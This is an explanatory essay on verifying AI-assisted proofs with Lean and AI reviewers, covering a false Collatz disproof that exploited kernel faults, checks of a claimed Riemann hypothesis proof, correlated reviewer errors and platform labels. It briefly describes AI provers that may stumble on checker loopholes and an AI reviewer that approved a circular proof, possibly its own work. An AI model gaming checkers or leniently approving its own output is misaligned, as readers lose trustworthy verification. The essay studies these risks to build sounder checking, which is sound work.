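In December 2025 Rute (2025) complained on the Lean community's forum that there was no clear guidance on using Lean to verify a contentious theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who writes the Xena Project blog, supplied some on November 12, 2026, in the form of four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
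3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but its kernel will never accept a proof of it, because it is false.

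Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a very short proof.

A formal statement can also be correct but state a theorem other than the paper's main one. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which algebraists have been trying to settle since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The Xena Project post points out that OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it covered the main results, so readers who assumed it did were mistaken.

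Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

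Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is decent evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, for example, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be impossible to prove. But if the list had an extra entry, or one family were defined so loosely that it included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and the proof could still succeed. Someone has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

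Answering the second question takes serious hardware for large projects. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. The answer can also change over time. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, and two no longer compiled under the newest Lean. A report of a successful check should therefore name the Lean version.

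The third question arises because a theorem's wording can stay the same while its meaning changes. In a project with millions of lines, one file might redefine a term that the final theorem uses, or add the conclusion as an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. To guard against this, the organizer can write a short "challenge" file containing only the intended statement, and a tool called comparator tests the submitted code against it. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, a pass guarantees that the code proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's checks. These guarantees assume, among other things, that the kernel is correct and that the code cannot escape the protected environment it runs in.

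The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. This default is sensible because an AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its proof may stumble on a loophole without any intent to deceive.

### Matching the statement to the paper

Comparator can show that the code proves the challenge statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the paper's claim. When AI reviewers make this judgment, their shared errors can affect it. Anthropic's check of its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had this weakness, because models reviewed a translation by other instances of themselves.

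Artificial Wasteland's results show how little the kernel helps with checking that a written claim matches its proof. Six kernel checks accepted all 26 files, but AI agents that compared the files with the site's pages found 13 claims that went beyond what the files prove. The site corrected those, and the agents listed 20 other discrepancies to deal with later. In most of the 20, the file proves a result about a formal definition, but the page applies it to the real thing that the definition represents. For example, a theorem about rearranging a list of 52 numbers doesn't show that a person shuffling cards follows that rearrangement. Instances of an AI model write the site, so the agents that checked it may well belong to the same model family. They found many mistakes anyway, but nobody knows how many they missed.

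Suppose one formal statement in eight does not match its paper, which is close to the share in OpenAI's release, and an AI reviewer accepts 10% of the mismatches and 90% of the correct statements. One approval reduces the chance of a mismatch from 12.5% to about 1.6%. A second reduces it to about 0.2% if the reviewers' errors are independent, to about 0.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and not at all if the second reviewer is a copy of the first. Lean greatly reduces the reviewers' work because they don't have to check the proof, but correlation between their errors on the statement still makes a second approval less informative.

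Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can reliably resolve the ambiguities of mathematical English in every possible text. In their framework, this is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do either. The result limits methods that have to work for all texts, but two specialists can still agree on what a particular line means. Most of the practical difficulty is getting them to read it.

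Their other point, that a Lean check may give no support to the written argument, matters more to readers of papers. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the printed proof may still be wrong. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma or technique from it needs someone to have checked that lemma or technique too.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

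The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language.

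Each of the two programs omitted a check that the other performed, and Kumar's file got past both. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault in Lean. The Lean developers had a fix ready within an hour, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced it the same day. Nanoda's developers had fixed its fault about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the file. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

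A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had modeled that part of the program on the kernel. The problem of model families also occurs in ordinary software, since lean4lean was not independent of the kernel despite having a different name and developer.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was skeptical of second checkers. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got through a kernel, and compared carrying a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He would rather have a smaller kernel, with fewer places where faults could go unnoticed.

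Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in security to search Lean's kernel and found several more programming mistakes, all since fixed. According to de Moura, the second checker, nanoda, caught every one. So the two programs mostly fail in different places, and running both is worthwhile. Paulson's argument for small kernels still stands, because a smaller kernel should have fewer faults to catch.

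The Collatz case shows why a low error correlation on ordinary proofs is not enough. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, and their errors are independent. An honest mistake then gets past both one time in a trillion. But someone trying to get a false proof accepted can test the checkers separately, taking about a million attempts to find a fault in each. If one file can exploit both faults, as Kumar's did, the search takes about two million attempts instead of a trillion. A third checker would add about another million attempts, rather than making the search a million times longer as multiplying the error rates would suggest.

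The same thing can happen without an attacker. Like the sponsor who keeps asking reviewers until three approve, a developer who runs an AI prover until the checkers accept its output is selecting for proofs that pass, including any that pass because of a fault in the checkers. The danger is mostly theoretical so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone asked it to, and dismisses the apparent examples as publicity stunts.

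One protection is to finalize the proof first and then run a checker that the proof's author could not have tested it against. Another is to prove that the checker works. In October Lean began to ship with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its reliability. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that anything con-leche accepts has a counterpart in set theory, so the checker can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

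Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its reliability, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. Claude's authorship would be a bad sign in a reviewer of Claude's work, but it matters less here because Lean's official kernel checked the reliability proof, so nobody has to rely on Claude's opinion of it. People still have to read the formal statement of what "reliable" means, and a fault in the official kernel could in principle have let a bad reliability proof through. The compiler used to build con-leche could also be faulty. To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure.

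### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper because written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026), too many for any referee to read. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct, addressing Buzzard's four questions in turn.

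The statement was the easiest part to trust, because Alpöge did not write it. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof appeared. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

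Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The hypothesis leaves out its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Since natural numbers in Lean start at 0, the formula −2(n + 1) produces that list. The same convention caused the error in the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The hypothesis must also exclude 1, because the usual zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

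A reader can check that line in a few minutes, but it states the intended claim only if ζ is defined correctly. Loeffler and Stoll's project tested the surrounding definitions by using them to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result that certain evenly spaced sequences of numbers contain infinitely many primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof difficult or impossible.

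Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a plain data file with every step written out. The communities then wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement. Working from the exported file also kept any harmful instructions in the source code from affecting the checkers.

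Several kernels then checked the export. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. The table compares what happened to the two proofs.

| Checker | Who wrote it | False Collatz disproof | Riemann proof |
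|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Lean's developers | Accepted it, fault since fixed | Accepted |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | A week-old version accepted it, fault already fixed | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, partly modeled on Lean's kernel | Had the same fault as Lean's kernel | Accepted |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Did not exist yet | Accepted |
| con-ron | AI translation of con-leche | Did not exist yet | Accepted |

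When Sutherland's page was last updated that evening, the official kernel was still checking the export, and the released versions of con-leche and con-ron had declined to give a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche had accepted the proof. A careless summary of the page could have changed "declined" to "rejected," or counted the unfinished run as an approval. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities could report that the official kernel, con-ron and checkers from other contributors had also accepted the proof.

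Claude helped produce the proof and wrote one of the main checkers, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code. This overlap would be alarming if the checks were opinions about a written argument. But people developed Lean's kernel and nanoda separately, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun the checks from Sutherland's files. Those are much stronger reasons for confidence than the number of programs that accepted the proof.

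The announcement certifies the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge's code also proves a version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, and Sutherland's checks cover that too. People often call this version the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but some mathematicians use that name for a much broader claim. Sutherland's page specifies the narrower meaning, so readers won't think Lean checked the broader claim.

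On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. As in Castillo-Ramirez's check of published papers, the AI models were useful for the objections they raised.

Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) argues against being satisfied with a Lean certificate. Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority," because the reader has not examined the argument. His criticism seems too harsh on whether a theorem is true, since a skeptic can rerun the checks and read the statement, but it is fair about understanding. Nobody can yet explain in a few pages why the Riemann hypothesis is true,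 and adding more checkers will not provide that explanation.

### Claims about the world

Friedman also recalls Descartes' point that we learn about the world through senses that can deceive us, so we can't demand the same certainty about it as we do in mathematics. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure. Lean can check that the statistical method is valid as long as the researchers assigned patients at random and measured them accurately, but it can't check whether they did so.

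Rerunning the researchers' code on their data is the nearest equivalent to running a proof checker's kernel. It takes little effort and shows whether the published numbers came from that code, but it repeats any mistake in the code. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with very high public debt had average growth of −0.1% a year. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin could not reproduce this figure from public data. They obtained the original spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. Their corrected figure was 2.2%.

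Rerunning the spreadsheet would have given −0.1% every time. The faulty formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from the choice of years and the weighting of countries, so even with perfect code, reviewers would still have had to judge the most important choices.

New data can expose errors that no amount of work on the old data would reveal. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new participants. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. (A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, since chance or a difference in conditions can also explain it.)

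Replications can share errors too. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The team repeated the measurement that autumn with a different kind of beam and got almost the same result. The main cause was a loose cable in the timing equipment, which both measurements had used. ICARUS, an experiment in the same laboratory with its own detector, found that neutrinos from the same source did not travel faster than light.

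## What to require before calling a verification strong

Software engineers have had written rules for independent checking for decades, and a group of organizations that evaluate AI models published its own in 2025. Both sets deal mostly with who controls the checker. Someone relying on several approvals also needs to know whether the checkers will miss the same errors. A 1986 experiment shows that keeping checkers apart does not prevent this.

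### Rules that engineers and AI evaluators already use

In the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, on verifying software, the engineering association IEEE (2005) distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organization decides what to check, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
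- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot cut a check short by moving the money elsewhere.

The definitions come from an advisory annex. The current revision, which IEEE (2025) published two decades later, also covers hardware and whole systems.

Under the annex, checkers who share a tool with developers should first test it for errors that could hide errors in the software, unless it is an off-the-shelf product with a long history of use. A language model that helps write a proof and then reviews it is a shared tool. No model has a long history of use, so the equivalent precaution is to test it on seeded errors.

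IEEE grades five verification arrangements by how independent they are. In the strictest, "classical" verification, a separate organization has all three kinds of independence, and regulations generally require this where a failure could kill people. In the weakest, "embedded" verification, the developer's own staff do the checking. AI companies use "embedded" differently, since METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic work for a separate nonprofit. Their arrangement is closer to what IEEE calls "integrated" verification, in which outsiders work alongside the developers and lose some of their fresh viewpoint.

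The nearest equivalent for AI evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published in December 2025. It covers evaluations of AI systems, not of theorems. The company under evaluation must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose its conflicts. The forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) also calls for evaluators to keep editorial control and for their pay not to depend on their findings. It calls for companies to bring in several evaluators and let them report where they disagree.

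*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out several loopholes in the AEF-1 checklist. Evaluators must state whether their staff "simultaneously" work for the company being evaluated or its direct competitors. An evaluator who is discussing a job with the company can truthfully answer no, as happened in METR's assessment of Anthropic. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's equity stake.

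Disclosure makes these gaps less serious. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Readers can take that into account when Transluce evaluates either company. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators with an interest in the rules helped write them.

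Accounting goes further and bans some relationships outright. US rules forbid accountants to audit bookkeeping that their own firm did, however careful they are (elmerdata, *9 Judges, 2 Votes*). An equivalent rule for AI-written proofs would bar the model family that wrote a proof from being its only reviewer.

### Why separate teams are not enough

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. This works well if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in an experiment published in 1986.

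Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities work separately, each writing a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 test cases, and then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

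Some students made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can lose precision. Others made different mistakes that caused errors on the same inputs, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. The students were almost as independent as they could be in IEEE's sense, but they were all solving the same problem.

Voting still helped a lot. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs would fail about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million.

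Multiplying the programs' error rates was badly misleading even though, on average, a second program failed on only about 2% of the inputs on which the first failed. If two AI reviewers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, each accepts 37% of the false claims that the other accepts. The tasks are too different for a close comparison between these percentages.

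### Seven requirements for checking a claim

The table lists requirements for anyone who organizes a verification, based on these lessons and the experiments on AI reviewers. Some are established practice in other fields. Those marked as proposals follow from the evidence but are not in any standard discussed here.

| Requirement | How to test it | How it can still fail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
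| Blind verdicts | Each reviewer files a verdict with a third party before seeing any other review | A reviewer with web access finds an earlier review, or the paper mentions one | Established in journal refereeing |
| Different base models | Ask the developers, and compare the models' wrong answers to a few hundred hard questions | Models from different developers share training data and blind spots | Proposal |
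| At least one reviewer whom the claimant neither chose nor paid | Ask who would have picked a replacement if this reviewer had declined | The reviewer hopes for a job or future access | Established in journal refereeing |
| A different method of checking | Plant an error that the first method misses and see whether the other catches it | Both methods start from the same wrong definition or data | Established in science and engineering, though often optional |
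| All reviews published, including refusals | Register the reviewers and the number of runs in advance, then compare with usage records | The claimant makes private trial runs beforehand | Established for many drug trials, a proposal for AI reviews |
| Measured false agreement on seeded errors | Give the same reviewers, with the same prompts, claims known to be false | Real errors are subtler, or a developer updates the model after the test | Proposal, though testing single tools is established |
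| A named person who compared the statement with the paper | Ask that person to restate the theorem from the formal statement alone, then compare the result with the paper | The person knows Lean but not the field, or signs without reading closely | Experts already do this for some famous theorems; requiring it is a proposal |

Blind verdicts are worth insisting on because they take almost no extra effort, and once a reviewer has read someone else's conclusion, nobody can recover what the reviewer would have concluded alone.

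It matters most that the reviewer uses a different base model from the author, for the same reason that accountants can't audit their own firm's bookkeeping. Using different base models for two reviewers helps only modestly.

An outside reviewer protects against pressure and against a claimant who knows which reviewers are lenient. This requirement is stricter than the Forum's letter, which lets companies choose and pay their evaluators as long as the pay doesn't depend on the findings. The difficulty is finding another source of funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. A site that hosts mathematics papers could do something similar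 on a small scale by charging a fee per submission and drawing a reviewer at random from a list. Random draws would also rotate the reviewers, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends to keep evaluators from growing too familiar with the company they assess.

Knight and Leveson's result is the best argument for checking a claim by a different method. Three reviewers who read the same argument all face the same difficult steps. Searching for counterexamples, calculating small cases or proving the claim another way also involves difficult steps, but they are probably different ones.

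In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (August 2026), as elmerdata summarizes it, Yang Shu added an outside check, such as running a set of software tests, to a panel of AI judges. The panel's effective number barely changed, but its accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 percentage points on cases where the judges were split, and not at all elsewhere. elmerdata concludes that an independent signal has no value where the panel agrees. That would follow if the check counted as one more vote, because one vote can't overturn a large majority. But when every AI reviewer has approved a claim, a failed check by a different method should be enough to block it.

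Publishing every review prevents the claimant from hiding refusals, but no register can stop an author from running a model privately, revising the paper until the model approves, and only then registering that model as an official reviewer. The approval is genuine but gives readers almost no information, because the author already knew the verdict. An outside reviewer helps here too, provided the author doesn't know in advance which model and prompt that reviewer will use.

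Measuring false agreement checks whether an apparently diverse panel really catches different errors.

A check can succeed on one claim while readers repeat another, so the last requirement is that a named person compare the two claims and sign the result. The name gives readers someone to ask, and signing gives that person a reason to read carefully. This requirement is just as useful outside mathematics. In a drug trial, for example, the person should compare the abstract's main claim with the outcome the researchers measured.

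Any such list will change how authors behave. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that any signal an AI review system rewards becomes a target, so authors work on the signal and neglect things nobody measures. If sites reward approvals from three model families, authors will find the three most lenient ones. Hullman therefore wants developers to specify which decision each signal should inform, and under what assumptions. Here, the decision is whether to call a verification strong. An unmet requirement is a reason to hesitate, but meeting all seven does not prove that the claim is true.

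### Three verifications compared

Here are three hypothetical verifications of a new theorem. In the first, the mathematician who wrote the paper runs five copies of one model, and all five approve. In the second, one sponsor gets approvals from three model families and publishes every run and the prompts. In the third, Lean has accepted a formal proof, and two experts with no connection to each other or to the author have read the formal statement and agree that it matches the paper's theorem.

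| | Five copies | Three families | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind verdicts | Yes, in separate sessions | Yes, in separate sessions | Yes, if the experts worked separately |
| Different base models | No | Yes | Not needed for the proof steps |
| Reviewer whom the claimant neither chose nor paid | No | No | Depends on who recruited the experts |
| Different method | No | No | Yes |
| All reviews published | Unknown | Yes | Anyone with the files can rerun Lean |
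| Measured false agreement | No | No | No, and it matters only for the reading of the statement |
| Named person compared statement and paper | No | No | Yes, if the experts give their names |

The five copies show that one model found nothing wrong. If a reviewer accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, as assumed throughout, and half of all claims are false, a reader should be at most 90% confident, the same as after one run. The copies are therefore useful for cleaning up a draft but are a poor basis for a public label. The most valuable addition would be a strong model from another family, run by somebody else. If its errors had a correlation of 0.3 with those of the first model, its approval would raise confidence to 95.8%, while five more copies would add nothing.

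The three families provide much better evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 because some claims are more deceptive than others, the chance that the theorem is false falls to about 1 in 43. A shared prompt could make the true chance higher, but anyone can read the published prompts and rerun the models, which makes it much harder for the sponsor to mislead. All three families could still share a blind spot, so a different method of checking would add the most. A fourth family with the same correlation would lower the chance that the theorem is false only to 1 in 67, while a check by another method, with the same acceptance rates but unrelated errors, would lower it to about 1 in 375.

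The formal proof is by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is true. The most useful additional check would be to run the comparator tool to confirm that the code proves exactly the statement the experts read.

A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 4 from the printed paper may still learn more from the three imperfect AI reviews than from the formal proof, unless that proof includes the same lemma.

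### Cost and the case for one good reviewer

Seven requirements are too many for routine claims, but most claims don't need a strong verification. For these, a label such as "one AI review found no errors" is accurate and takes little work to justify.

The requirements also differ widely in cost. Separate sessions, a call to another developer's model and a public log of every run cost very little. Seeded-error tests cost more, but a site can reuse one test for thousands of papers until the models change. In the experiment where six models rated conference papers, each review cost 5.8 cents. At that price, having three reviewers judge 1,000 false claims and 1,000 true ones would cost about $350. More thorough reviews at $3 each would raise the total to $18,000, and someone would still have to prepare and check the test claims. A large site could afford that, but a single author would have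 to rely on published tests.

Expert time is scarce, so the organizer can save it for the tasks where a mistake shared by the AI reviewers would do the most damage, such as comparing a formal statement with the paper.

The other objection is that one accurate reviewer can beat a diverse panel, and the experiments on accuracy and model families showed that this can happen. Acceptance by one reviewer that accepts 90% of true claims and only 2% of false ones leaves a reader 97.8% confident in a claim. Acceptance by three reviewers that each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3, leaves the reader 97.6% confident at three times the cost. If the budget covers only one review, it should go to the best reviewer available.

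Showing that a reviewer accepts only 2% of false claims of the relevant kind takes a seeded-error test. That figure will also be too low once authors screen their drafts with the same model. A second reviewer protects against this even if it is somewhat less accurate, as long as the authors haven't screened with it too. So it makes sense to start with the best reviewer and add others that catch what it misses.

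### Asking for more when an error would cost more

A single threshold for all claims, such as 99% confidence, would be stricter than necessary for a seminar remark and dangerously low for a theorem used to secure bank transfers. IEEE instead assigns software to one of four integrity levels, based on how bad a failure would be and how likely the conditions that lead to it are. An error with catastrophic consequences puts software in one of the top two levels even if its triggering conditions are infrequent, while an error with negligible consequences never puts it above level 2.

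The same reasoning can tell an organizer whether to add a check. It is worth adding if

reduction in the chance of accepting a false claim × cost of relying on a false claim > price of the check + cost of its wrong refusals.

After the three model families approved the theorem, the chance that it was false was about 2.4%. A check by another method that catches 90% of errors would reduce the chance of accepting a false theorem by about 2.1 percentage points. The check is worth about $21 if relying on a false theorem would waste $1,000 of a researcher's time, and about $210,000 if it would force a company to replace a $10 million system. The check would also wrongly reject a tenth of true theorems, so the organizer should subtract the cost of investigating those rejections from its value.

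Usually nobody knows these numbers well enough to calculate with them, so a rough scale is more practical. In the proposed scale below, each row includes the requirements in the rows above it.

| Who would rely on the claim | What to require |
|---|---|
| A reader deciding whether to open the paper | One strong AI review, described as exactly that |
| Researchers who will build on the result | A reviewer from outside any model family that helped write the proof, all reviews published, and a named person who compared the statement with the paper |
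| A field that will treat a famous problem as solved | Blind verdicts, a different method of checking, and a reviewer whom the claimant neither chose nor paid |
| Patients, or users of a safety or security system | Measured false agreement, and a separately funded organization that chooses what to check |

The claimant should not choose the row, because a claimant who wants a quick approval has a reason to understate the stakes. The row can also change after the verification. When engineers reuse old software in a new system, IEEE has them reassign its integrity level for the new use. Similarly, a lemma that one AI reviewer approved for a blog post needs its row reassigned if someone later builds an encryption scheme on it.

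## How platforms label verified claims and what a label should say

Most readers see only a badge, a status or a count of reviews on the page that hosts a claim, not which requirements its verification met. These labels vary considerably across seven websites and one conference. Judging by their public descriptions, none of the eight requires reviewers from different model families, or with different sponsors, before it grants its best label.

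### What the labels mean

Some labels record only that Lean accepted a proof. Left to Solve, which the French engineering student Guillaume Baud launched in late November, lists mathematical problems for people's own AI agents to try to solve. There, "a proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts." The leaderboard shows each account with the tool and model it used.

Open Goat is a public project in which AI agents work on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The legend on its page *Does P = NP?* distinguishes "checked, a result" from "conjecture, unchecked". *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes what "checked" requires. The proof must build in a fixed version of Lean, pass a second check by Lean's kernel, prove exactly the recorded statement and use only its three standard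 axioms. Another AI agent judges whether that statement means the same as the plain-language sentence next to it. Human review has a separate status, according to GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026).

ProofAtlas distinguishes most clearly between a valid formal proof and an accepted result. Of the nine results on its front page, five are labeled "Lean formalization checked · acceptance review open", three are labeled "Accepted in ProofAtlas", and one is labeled "unverified manuscript". Each label applies to a particular version.

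The Erdős problems site, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs, also records Lean solutions separately from a problem's status. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which tracks the site's database, explains that a Lean solution may appear there before the status changes to "resolved".

Prove2Me breaks results from papers and textbooks into small Lean statements, grouped into "missions", each with a named captain. Some missions are marked "Reviewed", a label the front page does not define. The label appears on an unfinished mission, so it presumably refers to the statements and not to finished proofs.

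The other platforms publish opinions. bigcompute-science's *Audit Log* lists 62 AI reviews of 20 computational findings in mathematics and names the model and developer behind each review. Its Gold badge requires at least three published papers that support the methods, Silver requires one, and Bronze marks a new observation. A correct discovery with no precedent would therefore get the lowest badge.

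ProofForum is meant for AI-generated proofs that people then examine. Its founder hopes that mathematicians will find gaps, make corrections and eventually certify that a proof appears correct, with separate credit for generating and verifying it (Trombetti, *ProofForum*, 2026). Trombetti has submitted AI-generated papers to the site and admits not having checked every detail.

In a trial, the AAAI-26 conference gave each main-track paper one extra review, marked as AI-written. The review had no score or recommendation, so authors could not count it as an approval. Human reviewers and chairs made the decisions.

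| Platform | Main label and its meaning | Who or what grants it | What the public sees | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bigcompute-science | "Verified": a claim fits the literature, or a rerun gave the same numbers | AI reviewers, or the site's own agent | Each reviewer's model and developer, but not who ran it | A harsher review lowers the badge |
| ProofAtlas | "Lean formalization checked" and, separately, "Accepted" | Lean, then an acceptance review | Who gets credit for the release and, for some results, the number of reviews | The status covers one version |
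| Left to Solve | Lean accepted a proof of the listed statement | Lean, with later adjudication | The solver's account, tool and model | Adjudication can reclassify a result |
| Prove2Me | "Completed": presumably, every statement in the mission has a proof | Lean | The mission's captain | No procedure on the front page |
| ProofForum | A proof appears correct | Mathematicians | Separate credit for generating and verifying is an aim | Readers point out gaps and propose corrections |
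| Open Goat | "Checked": Lean accepted the recorded statement | Lean, while an AI agent judges the wording | Contributors | Correction notes and a "refuted" label |
| Erdős problems site | "Resolved": proved, disproved or otherwise solved | The site's maintainers | Credits and references | Maintainers edit the entry |
| AAAI-26 | No AI approval, only a marked AI review | Nobody | That an AI wrote the review | Human reviewers can disregard it |

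### Counting reviews instead of independent reviewers

Colin Snyder's Star Fleet Math, a smaller project, comes closest to having a rule about model families. GPT-5.6 looks for a proof, Claude Fable reviews it, and Snyder may then review it too. The two models therefore come from different families, but Snyder chose and runs both. The site labels the results "Solution Proposed", an appropriately cautious label.

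ProofAtlas takes model families into account when it ranks open problems by importance, which is separate from checking proofs. Its *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) gives the assessments of OpenAI and Claude models a weight of 1.00, GLM 0.95 and DeepSeek 0.90. For proof checks, the front page shows four reviews for each of its three accepted results but does not name the reviewers. By Kish's formula, four reviews are equivalent to 4 independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, 2.1 if the correlation is 0.3, and 1.1 if it is 0.9.

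The log on bigcompute-science shows how counting reviews or models can mislead. One finding has three reviews but lists only one model, OpenAI's o3-pro. Another has reviews from three models, all made by OpenAI. According to the page, "confidence compounds" as reviews accumulate, but it compounds much less if the new reviewers make the same mistakes as the old ones.

In every entry on the site's log, the overall badge is the lowest that any listed reviewer gave, so adding a lenient reviewer can't raise it. This is a good safeguard because the reviewers differ a lot in strictness. In the verdicts shown, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted eight of 14 findings without asking for changes, and o3-pro accepted none of 19. The site's research agent runs on Claude Code, so Claude may be reviewing work that it helped produce. That could explain the difference, but o3-pro could also just be stricter with everything.

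One of the eight findings that Claude accepted had a circular proof, in which the third step assumed the conclusion. Two days later o3-pro asked for a revision and resubmission, and the authors rewrote the argument.

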